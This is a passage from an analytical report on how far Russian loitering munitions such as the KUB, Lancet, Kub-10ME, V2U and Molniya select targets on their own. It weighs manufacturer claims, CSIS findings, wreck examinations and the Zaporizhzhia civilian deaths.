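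According to the same entry, the KUB is not designed to attack moving targets, a detail Allen did not use. A drone that kept a target lock through its camera should be able to follow at least a slow truck, so the KUB is more likely to fly to a fixed point, whether somebody typed in the coordinates or took them from a picture. If this is right, the KUB had even less autonomy than Allen supposed. The catalogue mentions Russian defence ministry footage of a KUB attack on M777 howitzers, which stay in one place while firing.

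The catalogue also records some analysts' view that the operator loads a picture of a type of target, such as an Abrams tank, and the KUB then searches for a match. Kahn attributed a similar description to ZALA Aero, but neither Rostec's announcement nor the AIVI text contains it.

Watts and Bode write that both ways of aiming point to a human in the loop, including the one in which the operator authorises attacks on objects that fit a preset profile. With that method, a person approves the specific target only if the drone waits for approval after finding it. If the operator approves "tanks" before launch and the drone picks one, it is an autonomous weapon. Watts and Bode's longer report leaves open whether an operator checks the match before the drone strikes. The idea that the drone searches for targets is itself an interpretation of one ambiguous phrase, and nobody has published a demonstration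 of such a search.

### From the KUB-2 to the Kub-10ME

Kalashnikov has since enlarged the KUB, and the descriptions of newer versions do mention autonomous targeting or artificial intelligence.

| Version | Publicly shown | Warhead | Range | Aiming, as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUB-BLA | February 2019 | 3 kg | about 40 km | Coordinates entered by hand or taken from an image |
| KUB-2E | February 2025 | up to 4.6 kg | over 40 km | Preset satellite-navigation coordinates |
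| KUB-2-2E | UMEX 2026 | 4.6 kg | 40 km | Preset coordinates, live video control or autonomous optical targeting |
| Kub-10ME | May 2026 | 10–11 kg | over 100 km | Homing head with "elements" of AI |

The KUB-2 reportedly first appeared in combat in January 2025, when a Ukrainian drone intercepted one. A month later Kalashnikov exhibited the KUB-2E in Abu Dhabi. Kalra (2025) reports in *IDEX 2025* that it needs a crew of three and strikes preset coordinates, which Kalashnikov's Skat-350M reconnaissance drone can relay to it. Military Africa likewise describes another, longer-range KUB munition as flying to a position supplied by a person or another system.

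The claim of automatic targeting concerns the KUB-2-2E, an export model shown at the UMEX arms fair in the United Arab Emirates. Khomenko (2026), in *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export*, lists three modes, the last of which is "autonomous optical-electronic targeting". He writes for UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, and takes the information from the Ukrainian site Defense Express. His headline calls the drone "AI-Enabled", which is an inference from the third mode. That mode's name could equally describe a drone that finds its own targets or one that locks onto a target the operator has chosen.

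Khomenko adds that Russian media had hinted at the capability earlier, including in videos of the drone in combat. As with Kalashnikov's gun station, a video of a hit cannot show whether the weapon chose its own target. Examining the electronics of the intercepted KUB-2 might have revealed more, but Khomenko cites no such examination.

In August 2026 Alan Lushnikov, the head of Kalashnikov, said that the Kub-10ME had a homing head "with elements of artificial intelligence" and that deliveries to the troops had begun, according to Belkin's *Глава "Калашникова" Лушников анонсировал поставки "Куб-10МЭ" в зону СВО* (2026). He did not explain what those elements do. The accompanying 31-second video appears to show only the front half of the drone, as Rozouvan (2026) notes in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition 'soon to appear on frontline'*.

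A homing head normally provides terminal guidance, steering the drone through the last seconds of flight, which would be useful even if a person chose every target. Allen had predicted that jamming would push Russia towards more autonomous drones, and a drone that can steer itself in those seconds does not need its radio link when jamming is most likely to cut it.

Yuri Knutov, a historian of Russia's air defence forces, told the radio station Govorit Moskva that software finds targets for the Kub-10ME but the operator still decides whether to strike. The operator must therefore see what the drone has found. Rozouvan reports that it is unclear whether the Kub-10ME needs a Skat-350M to relay its signals at more than 100 km. If the link fails before the operator has approved a target, the drone must either abandon the attack or choose a target itself, and Kalashnikov has not disclosed which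 it does.

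## How much of a Lancet attack is left to the machine?

Most public evidence suggests that people select the target in a Lancet attack and that the drone may steer itself in the last part of the flight. The Lancet is ZALA Aero's second loitering munition, a drone of up to 12 kg with two sets of X-shaped wings. Kalashnikov presented it in June 2019, four months after the KUB. Hromadske's *Lancet drones that attacked Kyiv contain components from Western countries* reports that Russia began testing it in Syria in 2020 and used it against Islamist fighters in Idlib province in April 2021. Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine since late 2022. CSIS's April 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* puts the number of launches in September 2025 at about 400.

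Kalashnikov's first press release called the Lancet "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", a phrase that UAS Vision's *New Loitering Munition from ZALA Aero* (2019) reprinted. In Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov completes kamikaze ZALA drone trials*, the Lancet instead detects "the assigned target" independently, which suggests that somebody has already chosen the target. Vladimir Dmitriev had said in 2017 that the gun's neural network could decide how to act. According to Army Recognition, Dmitriev, by then Kalashnikov's director general, said that a television link let an operator control the Lancet even in the final stage of flight.

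### One attack, step by step

CSIS pieced together how ZALA Aero's drones work as a group from public documents, Russian Telegram channels and interviews, including some with Ukrainian soldiers. Set against the targeting sequence, an attack looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A reconnaissance drone films an area | The crew that sends it there |
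| Detect | Software on the drone marks objects in the video, which the crew also watches | Software and crew |
| Identify | The software classifies the objects and works out where they are | Software proposes, people check |
| Select | The ground station picks one object as the target | People |
| Decide to attack | The crew commits a Lancet and sends it coordinates and images | People |
| Guide | The Lancet flies to the place and dives | The operator, or software once the operator hands over |

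CSIS describes this as a human-in-the-loop arrangement in which the Lancet mainly carries out decisions made elsewhere. ZALA Aero's publicity piece *Russian Defense Ministry* relays a similar account from the ministry, in which reconnaissance drones send coordinates and video to a command post and Lancets then strike "confirmed targets". A "semiautomatic" system corrects the flight path for weather and the target's movement.

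CSIS writes that operators and "ground infrastructure" share the work of checking targets and deciding on attacks, but does not separate what people do from what the station's computers do. It also does not explain whether the images sent to the Lancet show the particular vehicle a person picked or only a type of vehicle. The KUB's "targeting image" is ambiguous in the same way.

### IRRA, or "Ira"

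Several of these steps rely on IRRA, software that ZALA Aero calls an intelligent guidance and target recognition system. On a civilian flight over a pipeline, for example, IRRA runs on the drone and examines ordinary and thermal video as the camera records it. When it detects something unusual, such as a hot spot, it marks it in the picture, calculates the coordinates and sends an alert to the ground station. A separate data platform lets people elsewhere watch the same marked video. Because the drone does the processing, nobody has to wait for it to land or search hours of footage.

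The military use follows the same pattern, with guns and vehicles instead of hot spots. ZALA's *Intelligence reconnaissance* describes IRRA on Z-16 reconnaissance drones near Kherson picking out priority targets, such as a firing gun or a camouflaged position, and sending the data to strike units. This ranking influences which objects the crew considers first, even if a person makes the final choice.

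CSIS found the link to the Lancet through an interview with one of the drone's operators. He said that in the last phase of an attack he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS searched for the name, found IRRA in descriptions of ZALA Aero's civilian drones, and concluded that the civilian and military drones probably use the same software. Ira is the everyday short form of the Russian name Irina, so it would be a natural nickname for IRRA.

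In June 2026 ZALA Aero said that the Lancet carries IRRA, which is stronger evidence than a similar name alone. The civilian and military versions may still differ considerably, because a network trained to find leaks and fires would need new training images before it could recognise a tank.

### Wrecks, videos and witnesses

Ukrainian and Western researchers have found Jetson computers in Lancet wrecks. These small modules, made by the American company Nvidia, can run neural networks on live video. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso reviewed photographs and reports of dismantled drones for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. His summary says the Jetson lets the Lancet "autonomously seek and track specific objects", but the body of his report says only that the drone "reportedly" can do this. The report also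 describes a crew of two and a ground operator to whom the module could send possible targets.

A Jetson could run a target lock or choose targets, depending on its software. Finding one in a Lancet shows that the drone has some capacity for image recognition, but not whether the operator or the software selects the target.

Videos give a little more information about the software. In 2024, according to the American military site SOFX, the Lancet's targeting display began to show vehicle names, such as the Leopard 2 tank, where it had previously shown only "target lock". An earlier version's lock had slid from a vehicle to a pile of debris. A simple tracker can make this mistake because it follows a patch of contrast without identifying the object. A network that recognises tanks could detect that the tracked object no longer resembles one.

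SOFX suggested that the new display might help the drone select targets without direct human intervention. But a label on an operator's screen shows only that the software can identify an object. SOFX also reported in the same article that scout drones still found the targets first.

In August 2026 the Russian Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika guessed from footage of a strike that the Lancet gathers several features of an object and then classifies it as suitable to hit, Lenta.ru reports. If the guess is correct, the software judges whether something is worth attacking. However, the video does not show whether an operator had already picked the object.

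Ukrainian official sources say that a person controls the Lancet. In February 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP (2024), which keeps a database of foreign parts in weapons, wrote that the Lancet follows a target and attacks after a command from its operator. In March 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence said that an operator guides the drone in real time, but that Russia was trying to add "elements of autonomous targeting" with Jetson modules, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions*. Military intelligence published its findings to argue for tighter sanctions, so it had a reason to stress the AI, and this gives some weight to its acknowledgement that an operator still guides the Lancet.

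In April 2026, a representative of Russia's arms export agency told Janes that the reconnaissance drone in the export family had AI for detection and tracking. The new feature the representative mentioned for the loitering munitions was thermal imaging (Mandal 2026, in *DSA 2026*).

CSIS saw signs of a move towards "supervised autonomy", in which AI plays a decisive role once an attack has begun. ZALA Aero had reportedly retrained its networks on more and better images so that the Lancet could aim at a vehicle's weak points. This leaves the software a limited decision, such as aiming at the engine deck instead of the turret, after a person has chosen the tank.

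ZALA Aero also credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would be a hard test for automatic guidance. Ukrainian technical specialists who discussed one such strike with CSIS doubted that the Lancet had steered itself, because they thought its manoeuvres in the video looked like those of a human pilot. Like the other video evidence, their judgement relies on footage that the Russian side chose to release, although they based it on the flight path rather than on a label or a sales claim.

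### Finishing an attack and choosing a target

ZALA Aero gave its clearest account of what the operator does and what the machine does in June 2026, at a naval show in Russia. The company said that the system marks potential targets and, once the operator has confirmed one, locks on and tracks it automatically. If the radio link then fails, the Lancet can still complete the attack, according to Lenta.ru, citing TASS. *Zala*, Balakirev's report for the Russian state news site Vesti, left out the operator's confirmation. Without that step, readers can easily mistake a drone that keeps its target lock through jamming for one that attacks without an operator's approval.

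Losing the link still means that nobody can call off the attack. Suppose an operator confirms a self-propelled gun as the target, and jamming cuts the link when the Lancet is one kilometre away. At 110 km/h, the top speed that Faragasso gives, the drone needs another 33 seconds to arrive. In that time an ambulance might pull up beside the gun, or the gun's crew might surrender. But a person has at least looked at the gun and judged it a proper target. When a drone selects its own target, it relies on resemblance to its training images instead of that judgement, and it may strike something that no person has seen.

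Critics such as Slijper of PAX expect this difference to shrink, and the Lancet shows how it could. Its software already marks possible targets, so an update that removed the request for confirmation might be enough to make the Lancet an autonomous weapon. Even with the request, an operator in a hurry may approve whatever the software has outlined.

The drone could also lose its lock on the target after losing its link to the operator. A drone that recognises vehicles might then look for another one. If it did, it would be selecting a target itself, even though a person had started the attack. ZALA Aero has not explained what the Lancet does in that situation.

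Some experts defend AI in weapons because a drone that can look before it strikes is safer than an artillery shell. Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), contrasts this argument with the opposition of rights groups and the Red Cross to AI weapons without a human in the loop. The argument works best for a weapon that can recognise a mistake and break off, but ZALA Aero has advertised only that the Lancet can continue an attack.

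### The Lancet over Kyiv

On 16 March 2026 a drone with X-shaped wings fell near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv. NV's *AI-powered Russian Lancet drone strikes central Kyiv for first time* reports that the Ukrainian military portal Defense Express identified it as a Lancet and, citing its own sources, said it could search for targets and strike "without a connection to an operator". The coloured circles on the drone resembled those on the V2U, a more autonomous Russian drone.

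Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, at first denied that the wreck was a Lancet. The centre of Kyiv is more than 200 km from the Russian border, while the Lancet's developers claimed a range of at most 130 km. He suggested that Russia had dropped the debris from a larger drone as an information operation, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Attacks Kyiv With Unidentified Drone With X-Shaped Wings* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence then confirmed that it was a Lancet. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the president's adviser on sanctions, said design changes had allowed the drones to reach the city under their own power.

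Sereda reports Beskrestnov's later, fuller explanation in *How the wreckage of the ‘Lancet’ ended up on Maidan*. Beskrestnov said Russian forces had waited for a favourable wind, removed the warheads from 40 Lancets and added batteries. They had also attached Lancet parts to larger Shahed drones. He said the aim was to leave wreckage in Kyiv. At that distance, according to him, the Lancets could be controlled at an altitude of 1.5 km but could not attack anything on the ground. His account would also explain why the mayor reported neither a fire nor casualties.

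Vlasiuk listed a laser sensor, a camera, extra memory and a processor among the parts in the wrecks. These would suit a drone that navigates without satellite signals, which is a different task from choosing a target. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told Ukrainian television that such drones search for an object that matches a stored picture. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, he describes a general principle and cites no examination of this drone's software. The wreck was probably a Lancet, but nobody has shown that it was looking for a target, and if Beskrestnov is right, it had no warhead.

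### The V2U and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The V2U is a better candidate for an autonomous weapon. CSIS, which does not attribute it to Kalashnikov, judges that it is likely the first fully autonomous drone Russia has used in combat. The strongest evidence is that the V2Us Ukrainian forces intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication. Those intercepted in June and July had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have controlled them. The later drones did have a Jetson computer, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a common image-recognition network. If a drone without a radio link finds and attacks a target that nobody assigned to it before launch, its software must have chosen the target.

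CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. This is weaker evidence, because the drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* also reports that the V2U selects targets by image recognition, but it relies on Ukrainian military intelligence, as CSIS did.

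On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. CSIS had written in April of civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" can include people who were only wounded.

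The drone in Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya, not a Lancet or a V2U. The Molniya is a cheap foam-and-plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages and a company called Sudoplatov later produced in series. CSIS's April study had described it as having only a target lock, which relied on contrast and movement and kept working if the signal failed. The version in Zaporizhzhia apparently carried different equipment, so the model name alone isn't enough to judge how autonomous a drone is.

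Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, probably a propane tank. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group transmitted radio signals. An unencrypted Jetson computer contained pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

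Together these findings are much stronger evidence than a Jetson module alone, though almost all come from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw the wrecks of two other drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographed modules were its products.

If the investigators are right, the software had a real but narrow choice. People had already picked a civilian petrol station, and the drone had to find a tank there. It hit a wall before reaching one because it failed to get around a nearby building. The deaths therefore resulted from the human choice of target and the drone's failure to navigate, and they provide little evidence of how well the software recognises its targets.

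Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.
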